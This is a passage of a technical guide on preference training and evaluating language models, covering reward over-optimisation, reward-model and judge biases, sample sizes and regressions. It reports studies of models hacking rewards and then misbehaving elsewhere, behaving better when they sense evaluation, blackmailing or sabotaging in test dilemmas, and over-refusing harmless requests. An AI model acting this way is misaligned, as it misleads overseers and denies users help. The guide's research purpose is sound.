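Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on the measure based on user traffic and 43.7% on the one based on internal traffic, which comes from annotators, researchers and content specialists. In the live A/B test, engagement breadth rose by a negligible 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had gained 4.47% in breadth and 18.2% in depth.

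The paper is slightly unclear about what the two win rates are. The text describes them as results on two kinds of traffic, but according to a chart caption they come from two reward models, each trained on one kind. If the caption is right, the warning was stronger, because a reward model trained on different labels rated version 12 worse than its predecessor.

Nie and colleagues attribute the problem to the policy moving into regions where the reward model was unreliable, which is over-optimisation. They call it overfitting of the reward model, but memorised prompts are an unlikely explanation because they kept the evaluation conversations separate from the training ones.

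Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, and Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it. Emoji can't be the whole explanation, since version 11 had one of the best results.

Meta now keeps the win rate under its reward models below 65%, aims for 60%, and treats a large gap between the two measures as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement recovered. The evidence for the exact numbers is thin because they rest on one failure in eight releases. The later versions also had the new emoji data, which may explain part of the recovery.

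The 65% limit also depends on Meta's small steps from one version to the next. A first round of DPO can improve quality much more. In the grid study of learning rate and β, DPO models beat their SFT starting point about 73% of the time, according to an LLM judge that had not supplied the training signal. The limit applies only to the reward that the model trained on, and a team that stopped every run at 65% could throw away good models.

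Reward-model win rates overstated the gains between Meta's earlier versions. Before the public launch, each new version beat the last in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons scored by reward models, but in only 50.2% to 52.5% of those judged by people. Another team can find its own limit by recording both win rates for every release and noting where they diverge. The gap between two differently trained reward models is probably a more useful warning sign across teams, because it doesn't depend on how large a step the team took.

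### Rufus-Air: a short run with frequent checks

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* recipe is designed to limit over-optimisation before it happens. RLHF comes last, so the model spends less time training on a reward it can exploit. The reward is the score from the openly available Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, minus a penalty that grows with length. Every five steps, the developers scored the model's answers to prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests that was not in the training data, and they released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

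The choice of prompts mattered as much as the penalty. Training on all the prompts from Anthropic's 2022 preference data damaged coding and instruction following, so the developers removed examples with empty or degenerate responses and kept 75,815 examples. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model could not score the answers reliably. Reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning got worse. Prompts with complicated instructions or tool use also failed because the reward model could not score the answers reliably.

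With the final settings, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks the developers tracked changed by at most 1.3 points. These results are more credible because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was not used in the reward.

The score checked every five steps is weaker protection. It uses new prompts but the same reward model, so a style of answer that the reward model overrates also raises this score. The developers used Arena-Hard prompts for both monitoring and testing. If they picked iteration 29 by that score, the reported gains are slightly inflated.

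### Length and style

Reward models trained on human preferences tend to reward surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt.

Developers have tried to stop reward models from favouring long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one behind Rufus-Air, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, a correct answer of nearly 500 words and a short wrong one. An older model favoured the long answers, but several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so strongly that they scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

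All five models scored a confident wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by removing the direction in the model's internal activations that separates, for example, long answers from short ones. This barely affected overall accuracy, but it did not work for sycophancy.

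A length penalty is simpler, but it can replace one problem with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, with and without a penalty. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, and the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose. Multiple-choice scores didn't change. The same training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence.

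One likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a model trained to be brief drops it, and the reward model scores the result as confident. Unlike over-optimisation, this fault comes from editing the reward, and it can appear after quite moderate training.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias. They recommend a short training run or best-of-n sampling against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the model's responses. A product team would have caught the drop in accuracy by testing the model on a few hundred factual questions from its own field. The benchmarks reported for Rufus-Air's last stage include no measure of confidence, so they can't rule out a similar effect there.

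### What the other defences cost

A KL penalty also limits how much the model can improve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it gave no better quality at a given KL than training without a penalty and stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Meta's penalty is looser than the standard one because its reference model is a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints, so the reference shifts as the model changes. In the legal model, accuracy had already dropped by a third when the logged KL was only 0.007, so no KL value is safe for every project.

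Early stopping requires no extra training, but it does require a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model. Suppose a team compares ten checkpoints with the starting model, using 200 human judgements for each. Each win rate then has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the checkpoint with the highest score may have come first by chance. It is safer to look for the point after which several checkpoints in a row get worse.

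Using several reward models makes exploits harder, because a response has to get an undeservedly high score from all of them. It also multiplies memory use and scoring time. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites research in which groups of reward models reduced reward hacking without ending it, because the models shared errors. Combining the five models that favoured confident wrong answers, for example, would not have corrected that error. A less demanding option is to train on one reward model and keep another for evaluation. Meta trains with a model that scores each reply separately and, for evaluation, adds one that takes both replies as input together.

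Refreshed labels address the cause directly, because they teach the reward model about responses that the language model has only recently begun to write. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work showing that repeated relabelling slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each round. Each round also costs money. If the budget is small, the best pairs to label are probably those containing replies with unusually high rewards, since exploits would show up there. Using live user reactions instead does not prevent over-optimisation, as the exploits in Cursor's live training and the sycophantic ChatGPT update showed.

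### When reward hacking spreads

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack their rewards in production-like RL also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. Safety training did not fully fix this. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a model could behave well on prompts like those in its safety training and still misbehave on agentic tasks, where it acts through tools. In a later experiment, reported in *training a misaligned reward seeker*, a model trained to hack its rewards took part in simulated versions of recent unauthorised cyberattacks, while the checkpoint it started from never did. Ordinary behavioural tests showed little difference between the two.

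Anthropic mainly responds by fixing or removing training environments that reward bad behaviour, expanding its alignment training and testing for these behaviours before release. It also says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

These results concern agents, and they don't show that a chat model which pads its answers will develop worse behaviour. But if a team finds that its agent has been cheating on a task during RL, returning to a checkpoint from before the cheating began is safer than training away the visible habit, because the tests used to confirm the fix may not cover every situation the behaviour has spread to.

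## Measuring whether the trained model is better

To be testable, a claim that the new model is better must specify which prompts were used, who judged the replies, and what the model was compared with. For example, a team can test the claim that "on a random sample of last month's customer questions, our support staff prefer the new model's replies to the current model's."

Changing the prompts, the judges or the baseline can reverse the result. A model may win on the long, difficult requests in a public benchmark and lose on the two-line questions that customers send. Customers may prefer its replies while the company's lawyers prefer those of the model it was compared with. It may easily beat its SFT starting point and still lose to the current model with a better prompt. That last comparison shows whether the training was worth paying for, but it is easy to forget.

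### Four numbers that can move separately

A win rate compares two models on one set of prompts with one judge. An Elo rating puts many models on one scale, using all their results against one another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A 52% win rate corresponds to an Elo gap of 14 points, and a 60% win rate to a gap of 70 points. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with fixed answers that a model gets right. The reward-model score is the average reward that the reward model assigns to the trained model's responses. Online RL raises this score directly.

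Reward, Elo rating and benchmark accuracy can each rise without an improvement in the other measures. Reward can rise while quality falls, as it did with version 12 of Meta's chat model. A new model that only ties with its predecessor can still get a higher Elo rating if it beats a third model 70% of the time and the predecessor beat that model 60% of the time. Accuracy on mathematics can rise without changing the win rate on a shop's customer support questions, because those questions don't require proofs.

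Training can raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another, so a single benchmark can give the wrong idea of what the training did. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Rubicon-Preview, which other researchers had trained with RL from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The training raised the model's score from 30.6 to 39.2 on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, but lowered it from 85.4 to 82.7 on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit.

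### How many comparisons a win rate needs

With n independent comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±1.96 × √(0.25/n). For 100 comparisons that is about ±10 percentage points, so a measured win rate of 56% is compatible with a true win rate from 46% to 66%.

Planning a test also requires a view on how often it may miss a real improvement. The usual choice is a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equal models and an 80% chance of detecting a true one. If δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, then

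n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ² = 1.96 / δ²

For a 90% chance of detection, the 1.96 becomes 2.63, the figure that Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends.

| True win rate | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detection | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |

Close contests between models are common. Lee studied pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two answers. Of the pairs with at least 200 decided votes, 17.6% were within 10 points of even. On a similar site for code, the figure was 41%. A test of 200 comparisons that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal.

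Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements before committing to a full test. This works for spotting large differences but is unreliable for small ones. For example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 has an interval from 42% to 70%, so the full test could need fewer than 70 judgements or thousands. It is safer to choose the smallest improvement worth releasing and look up the sample size needed to detect it.

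Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. If people call 40% of pairs ties and the new model wins 52% of the rest, getting 4,900 decided comparisons takes about 8,200 in total. Counting each tie as half a win still requires about 8,200, because it moves the score closer to even, to 51.2%.

Repeated prompts are a less visible problem. If five people judge the responses to each of 100 prompts, the team has 500 judgements but not 500 independent ones. With m judgements per prompt and a correlation of ρ between judgements on the same prompt,

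effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, the 500 judgements carry as much information as 167 independent ones, and the interval is ±7.6 points instead of ±4.4. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a larger effect on a reading test with several questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. It is nearly always better to add new prompts than to collect more votes on old ones.

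The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. It draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the judgements for each, recomputes the win rate, and repeats this a thousand times to see how much the win rate varies. Intervals from this kind of resampling tend to be too narrow with fewer than 100 prompts, according to simulations in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

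For tests with fixed answers, both models should answer the same questions, and the team should analyse the difference question by question. Suppose the models score 70% and 73% on 500 questions. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval of ±5.6 points on the difference. If the models tend to get the same questions wrong, with a correlation of 0.5, the paired interval is ±4.0 points. That is still too wide to establish a 3-point gain, but pairing improves the precision without requiring more questions.

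Picking the best of many candidates takes even more data. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets, using a small Gemma model and 120 tickets with known answers. Choosing the top scorer on 20 random tickets would have selected a prompt worse than the best one 43% of the time. The same risk applies to choosing among checkpoints.

### How LLM judges work and where they lean

Few teams can afford 4,900 human comparisons per experiment, so most use an LLM judge. The judge receives the prompt, two responses marked A and B, and instructions about what counts as better, and returns A, B or a tie. The team then swaps the order of the responses and asks again. If the two verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie. Some teams also let the judge answer "Unknown", which *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends when the evidence is insufficient.

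The order of the answers is swapped because judges can favor one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs shown in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position strayed from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, which means that one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5, so a good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for others in the same family. Repeating the same question doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency between runs because it kept making the same mistake.

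Studies disagree on whether judges favour longer responses. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a response's extra length and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that when people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. These findings could both be true, since length may affect only close calls. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and warn against generalising from it. Close calls matter here because preference training often makes replies longer, and a judge that favours length will score this as an improvement.

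Judges also tend to favour their own writing. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the ranks that different judges give the same answer, so a model isn't counted as biased merely for writing well. Part of the effect may be a preference for familiar text, as *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites research suggesting that judges favour responses they find more predictable, whoever wrote them. If one model supplied the training labels or the chosen responses, a judge from the same family is therefore a poor choice for the final test. Hiding model names also helps, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels saying who wrote a response can bias verdicts in either direction.

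Raw agreement with people is a poor summary of how well a judge performs. In the Norman study, judges that matched people about 85% of the time on MT-Bench had a κ of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, the study's explanation, can't account for the whole gap, because with three possible verdicts, chance agreement of a third would turn 85% into a κ of 0.78. The 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, while the κ apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from the judges' trouble with ties.

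A judge's ranking also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect correctness rather than preference.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

The simplest correction uses human labels on a random subset. Suppose a judge prefers the new model in 60% of 1,000 comparisons. On 100 of those comparisons, chosen at random, the judge prefers it in 62% and people prefer it in 54%. The judge overrates the new model by 8 points on this subset, so the corrected win rate is 52%. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

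In Arawjo's simulated example, where the true answer is known, the correction uncovers a real gain. A plain-writing instruction improves feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens it, and the judge tends to score longer feedback higher. On 60 items, the judge's scores showed almost no difference (−0.08 points). The judge looked trustworthy because its agreement with human scores was 0.83. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the estimated gain was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

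Judge verdicts need correcting even when the judge agrees well with human raters. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a test using a judge with a κ of 0.81 still found a difference between two equal versions about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Collecting more verdicts makes this worse, because it narrows the interval around the wrong value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that when the judge was strongly biased, uncorrected intervals never contained the true human win rate, while corrected ones contained it about as often as they should.

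The correction has a price, which is that most of the judge's apparent precision disappears. With n human labels, N judge verdicts and a squared correlation ρ² between the two,

effective human labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

At ρ² = 0.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.6, 100 human labels plus 1,000 judge verdicts give the same precision as 156 human labels alone. The interval shrinks from ±10 points to ±8. Arawjo treats ρ² = 0.4 as the target and considers the judge not worth using below about 0.2, or a κ of roughly 0.43. Several judges in the Norman study are close to that lower limit on MT-Bench. Thousands of verdicts can measure the judge's preferences very precisely, but they add only modestly to what a team knows about people's preferences.

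The method requires that the human-labelled pairs be a random sample and that the team has not used them to adjust the judge's instructions. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per version.

### Judges and people on the same responses

Weng and colleagues compared LLM judges with people. They took 150 prompts from three open-ended benchmarks and collected answers from a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RL. Four judges and three non-expert annotators compared the answers without knowing which came from the model after RL.

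| Judge | Trained model wins | Tie | Trained model loses | Wins among decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7% | 26.7% | 14.7% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.0% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 81% |
| Majority of three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 85% |

In the first column, the judges look too generous to the trained model, but in the last, people favoured it slightly more strongly than the judges did. Both columns come from the same verdicts. A team that reports "the win rate" without saying how it treated ties could accurately give 51% (ties counted as non-wins), 71% (ties counted as half a win) or 85% (ties left out).

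The ties also mean different things. People called a tie when neither answer was clearly better, whereas many of the judges' ties were pairs on which their verdict changed after the swap. So the study supports the judges on which model is better, and it suggests that they detect differences that ordinary readers don't notice or don't care about. But the study was small and one model was clearly better, so it provides little evidence about how judges would do on two nearly equal models.

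For each of 258 conversations, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed the same advertisement before, early in, late in or after the same answer. People compared every pair of versions on six questions, such as which read more naturally and which they preferred overall. The comparisons covered both ads marked as sponsored and unmarked ads, and produced 18,576 judgements.

Eight leading models predicted each human verdict of A, B or tie. The best was right 48.1% of the time for marked ads and 50.3% for unmarked ones, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Swapping the two versions produced inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases on average, and in 24% for the most consistent model. A majority vote of all eight did not fix this. DPO on the human labels raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, from 36.5% to 55.8% on unmarked ads.

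These accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two annotators would agree on the same pair. Ai and colleagues show that people's average preferences are stable, but they don't show this agreement rate, which could be low with versions this similar. The average preferences are stronger evidence against the model judges. People preferred an unmarked ad late in the answer and a marked ad after the answer, while seven of the eight models preferred the ad at the end in both cases, often by a wide margin.

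The two studies suggest that LLM judges are reasonably good at confirming a large improvement in general quality, but unreliable on a narrow matter of taste unless a team has trained or corrected them with its own users' judgements.

Human comparisons also have gaps, because annotators see one reply at a time, on prompts that someone selected. Letting a few people who know the subject use the model freely for a few hours reveals other faults: a tone that becomes irritating by the tenth message, advice that is technically right but that no professional would give, or a habit of giving in when the user pushes. Hands-on testing gives no win rate, and two experts may disagree, so it can't show whether a model improved by 3 points. It is most useful for producing new test prompts. If an expert finds that the model invents part numbers, the next test should include twenty questions about part numbers.

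### Public arenas and reward-model benchmarks

Chatbot Arena lets anyone type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote, and it turns the votes into ratings. Its strengths are real users and a very large number of votes. However, it measures only its visitors' preferences on the prompts they type, and those visitors may be very different from a company's customers.

Developers can also tune their models to the arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions on the arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high by luck alone. The study also estimated that training on arena data could raise scores on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the arena, by up to 112% in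 relative terms. This evidence is from April 2025, and the arena's rules may have changed since.

Reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench measure how often a reward model or judge correctly ranks responses whose relative quality is known. A higher score doesn't guarantee a better training signal. In one of Weng and colleagues' experiments, a Skywork reward model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and an LLM judge working from checklists scored 77.0. But training the same 7-billion-parameter model with each raised its average score on three other benchmarks by 3.9 points with the Skywork model and 6.9 with the checklist judge. Two of those three test instruction-following, which suits checklists, and training with the Skywork model gave slightly better results on writing.

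Benchmark scores can also rise while the judgments behind them get worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a reward model that judges two responses on several criteria before choosing one. Rewarding only the final choice raised its accuracy on that choice from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%.

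### When the training data resembles the test

The simplest form of contamination is a test prompt that also appears in the training set. Weng and colleagues removed training prompts that matched a test prompt exactly, or that shared both long runs of words and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a name, with a test prompt. They removed 27 of 12,999 prompts, all from one writing dataset. This check takes little effort, and it should also cover prompts that annotators or users copied from public benchmarks.

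A harder case is training data that resembles the test without copying it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples to about 1%.

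Training on dilemmas similar to the test nearly solved the problem as measured by the test score, but separate automated audits, which covered different situations, showed no corresponding improvement. Another dataset, in which users face the dilemma and the assistant advises them, matched the gain on the test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million and did better on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

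Before the training, the test score sampled how the model behaves under pressure in general, but afterwards it mainly showed how the model behaves in dilemmas of that type. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known way of getting round a safety rule, because the test then covers the whole problem. This also applies to a support assistant that answers in the wrong language. A team that trains on test-like material to improve a broad quality, such as honesty or good judgement, needs a second test in a different format. Training can generalise well, and OpenAI reports that RL on a set of beneficial traits improved seemingly unrelated behaviour, but only a test unlike the training data can show whether it has generalised.

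Recent models also sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, and may then behave better than they would in use. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it. A product team can reduce the problem more easily by testing on real requests from its own traffic and avoiding staged scenarios where it can.

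### A minimal evaluation set for a small team

The set below takes a few people a day or two for each release. Its sizes are based on the statistics above and are only a starting point.

| Part | Size | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint | 500 recent prompts from the product | LLM judge, both orders |
| Final comparison with the current model | 500 other prompts | The same LLM judge |
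| Blind human comparison | 200 of those 500, chosen at random | Three people who know the product |
| Lost abilities | 300 questions with fixed answers | A program |
| Past faults | 50 prompts that caused complaints | A program or a person |
| Hands-on use | Half a day | One or two experts |

The judge should come from a different model family than the one that labelled the training pairs. The team can adjust the judge's instructions on the first 500 prompts but not on the second 500. All 1,000 prompts should come from different conversations, and none should appear in the training data. At two minutes a pair, the human comparison takes each person nearly seven hours. Three votes per pair make each verdict more reliable, but the sample size is still 200.

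Even if the model fails on none of the 50 past faults, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. If people call 40% of the 200 pairs ties, about 120 decided pairs remain, which is enough to detect a true win rate of 63% or more with 80% probability. If the judge's κ is around 0.6, correcting its 500 verdicts with the 200 human labels gives about as much precision as 260 human labels.

That is enough to evaluate a first round of preference training, which often produces large gains, but not to confirm a refinement that wins 52% of the time. A team that keeps making changes of that size will need a live experiment with thousands of users.

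## What preference training makes worse

A regression is a decline in something the team did not mean to change. If a support assistant sounds warmer after training but gets more refunds wrong, the extra errors are a regression. If the team had agreed beforehand that warmer replies could be 20% longer, the extra length is a trade-off. The size of a decline doesn't show whether it is a regression or a trade-off, so a team has to write down what it will accept before it sees the results. Over-optimisation is a separate problem, because it damages the quality that the reward was supposed to measure.

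### Version 7 of Meta's chat model

Nie and colleagues compared version 7, the last before the public launch, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model it came from. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores give a sense of scale.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 70B | Version 7 | Change | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Basic Python programs | 86.0% | 66.6% | −19.4 | 71.7% |
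| MATH | Competition mathematics | 68.0% | 50.5% | −17.5 | 51.9% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 46.7% | 39.3% | −7.4 | 32.8% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 83.6% | 79.5% | −4.1 | 60.4% |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 80.5% | 77.4% | −3.1 | 72.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 95.1% | 92.3% | −2.8 | 84.5% |
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | 87.5% | 84.8% | −2.7 | 84.4% |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 94.8% | 93.1% | −1.7 | 83.4% |

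On MATH and MBPP, version 7 did worse than a model about a ninth of its size. Meta accepted some loss in advance, since it wanted solid factual answers rather than top benchmark scores. But it also mixed Llama's own training data into SFT and DPO to protect these scores, so a 19-point drop was probably more than it had planned.

The table can't show which stage caused the declines, because Meta applied SFT, DPO and online RL between the two columns and published no intermediate scores. In some projects, one stage lowers scores and another raises them. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that SFT lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by an average of 20.5 points across its benchmarks, and that DPO then recovered 10.2 points. Comparing only the first and last models would have made DPO look harmful.

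Some of the loss may also come from the form of the answers. MBPP and HumanEval both test short Python programs, yet the MBPP score fell six times as far. A loss of programming ability should have lowered the two scores more evenly.

Two recent tests of preference training alone found much smaller effects. In *RoadMapper* (2026), DPO lowered Qwen3-32B's score on GSM8K from 79.8% to 78.1% and its score on 500 MATH problems from 88.4% to 87.8%, a difference of three problems. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, found no consistent loss relative to SFT on two 8-billion-parameter models. However, standard benchmarks may not include the task that suffers most.

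### Why unrelated tasks suffer

A model uses the same weights for everything it does. When training lowers the probability of a rejected reply, it changes weights that other tasks also depend on, and the DPO loss doesn't measure performance on those tasks.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) measured the effect of preference training on three tasks involving company filings. Training changed only a LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, equal in size to 0.034% of the model's parameters. Of the 549 training pairs, 378 preferred a long analytical answer to a shorter one without its figures and dates, and 171 preferred the right software tool to the wrong one. The results are averages over eight runs with different random seeds.

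| Task | Required output | Pairs covering it | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details | A record with three fields | None | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Calling a tool | A structured command | 171 | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Routing a question | One of five labels | None | 93.8% | 63.6% |

Gaps in the preference data, the usual explanation for regressions, explain only part of this result. Extraction had no pairs and did not regress, while tool calling had 171 and still lost some accuracy. Yuan suggests that the format matters. Most of the pairs rewarded long prose, which is very different from a one-label answer. Three tasks are too few to test that idea properly.

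Routing had already lost 8.6 points after 20 of the 180 training steps. Midway through training, about a fifth of the routing outputs were labels that don't exist, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end, the model invented fewer labels but more often chose a real label that was wrong.

Labels can also cause regressions, because annotators may choose the friendlier reply even when it contains a mistake. A few such pairs do little harm, but a dataset in which the friendlier reply nearly always wins does not reward the model for accuracy.

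### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety data often pairs a harmful request with a refusal as the chosen response. If many of these requests mention knives and no pair shows a helpful answer about knives, the model can lower its loss by refusing anything about knives, including a question about sharpening one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such cues refusal triggers and proposes accounting for the harmless ones when building the safety data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that the stock refusal sentence, as distinct from the explanation that follows it, contributes significantly to the problem.

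At Meta, the false refusal rate on internal traffic rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, which Nie and colleagues link to over-cautious safety tuning. Meta's annotators marked whether each reply was a false refusal, so the next rounds of data included corrections. By version 15, the rate had fallen to around 20% on internal traffic, and from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic.

Safety tuning can make a model refuse far more harmless prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The original refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, and the tuned versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

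Refusing more doesn't reliably make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 0.8% and 0.2%. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the audit doesn't identify the best training method, but it shows that a team should measure both rates and can reasonably aim to keep both low.

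### Answers that become alike

Under the formula for the best model, a mild preference can crowd out variety. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways to open a story, and raters prefer one of them to each of the others 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.2. At β = 1, the favoured opening's share rises from 10% to 12%. At β = 0.1, its share rises to 45%, or to 94% if raters prefer that opening 62% of the time.

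Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3 7B through training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
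| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |

The Think version's SFT data came from only two models, which probably explains why it lost so much diversity early in training. That left little diversity for DPO to remove. Vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more varied, so the models used different words for much the same content.

Some of this loss of diversity is welcome because it removes wrong answers. Less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval came from narrowing among correct answers, compared with 83% on IFEval. In creative writing, both versions beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons but lost 63% of its diversity. A customer who asks for ten product names would notice this loss, even though a judge who sees one story at a time would miss it.

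SFT alone can reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, May 2026) reported that larger base models wrote more varied stories, while their larger instruction-tuned counterparts wrote less varied ones. Training on more SFT examples also reduced variety. The paper's remedy requires changes to pretraining, which most product teams can't make. The loss is not inevitable, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied for their target and that further fine-tuning can correct the mismatch in either direction. A team that needs variety can draw its training responses from several models, as Karouzos and colleagues recommend, and measure variety after every training stage.

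### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, the gap is 0.2.

Base models are usually fairly well calibrated, and later training often makes their calibration worse. One explanation, cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that preference training makes the model neglect other answers that could be right. Developers seldom publish the effect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked reports on nine recent models and found that none included calibration.

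The evidence on whether DPO worsens calibration is mixed. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), the average calibration error fell slightly, from 0.112 after SFT to 0.101 after DPO.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B with three methods on the same data and measured how often a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

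| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct answer ranked above wrong |
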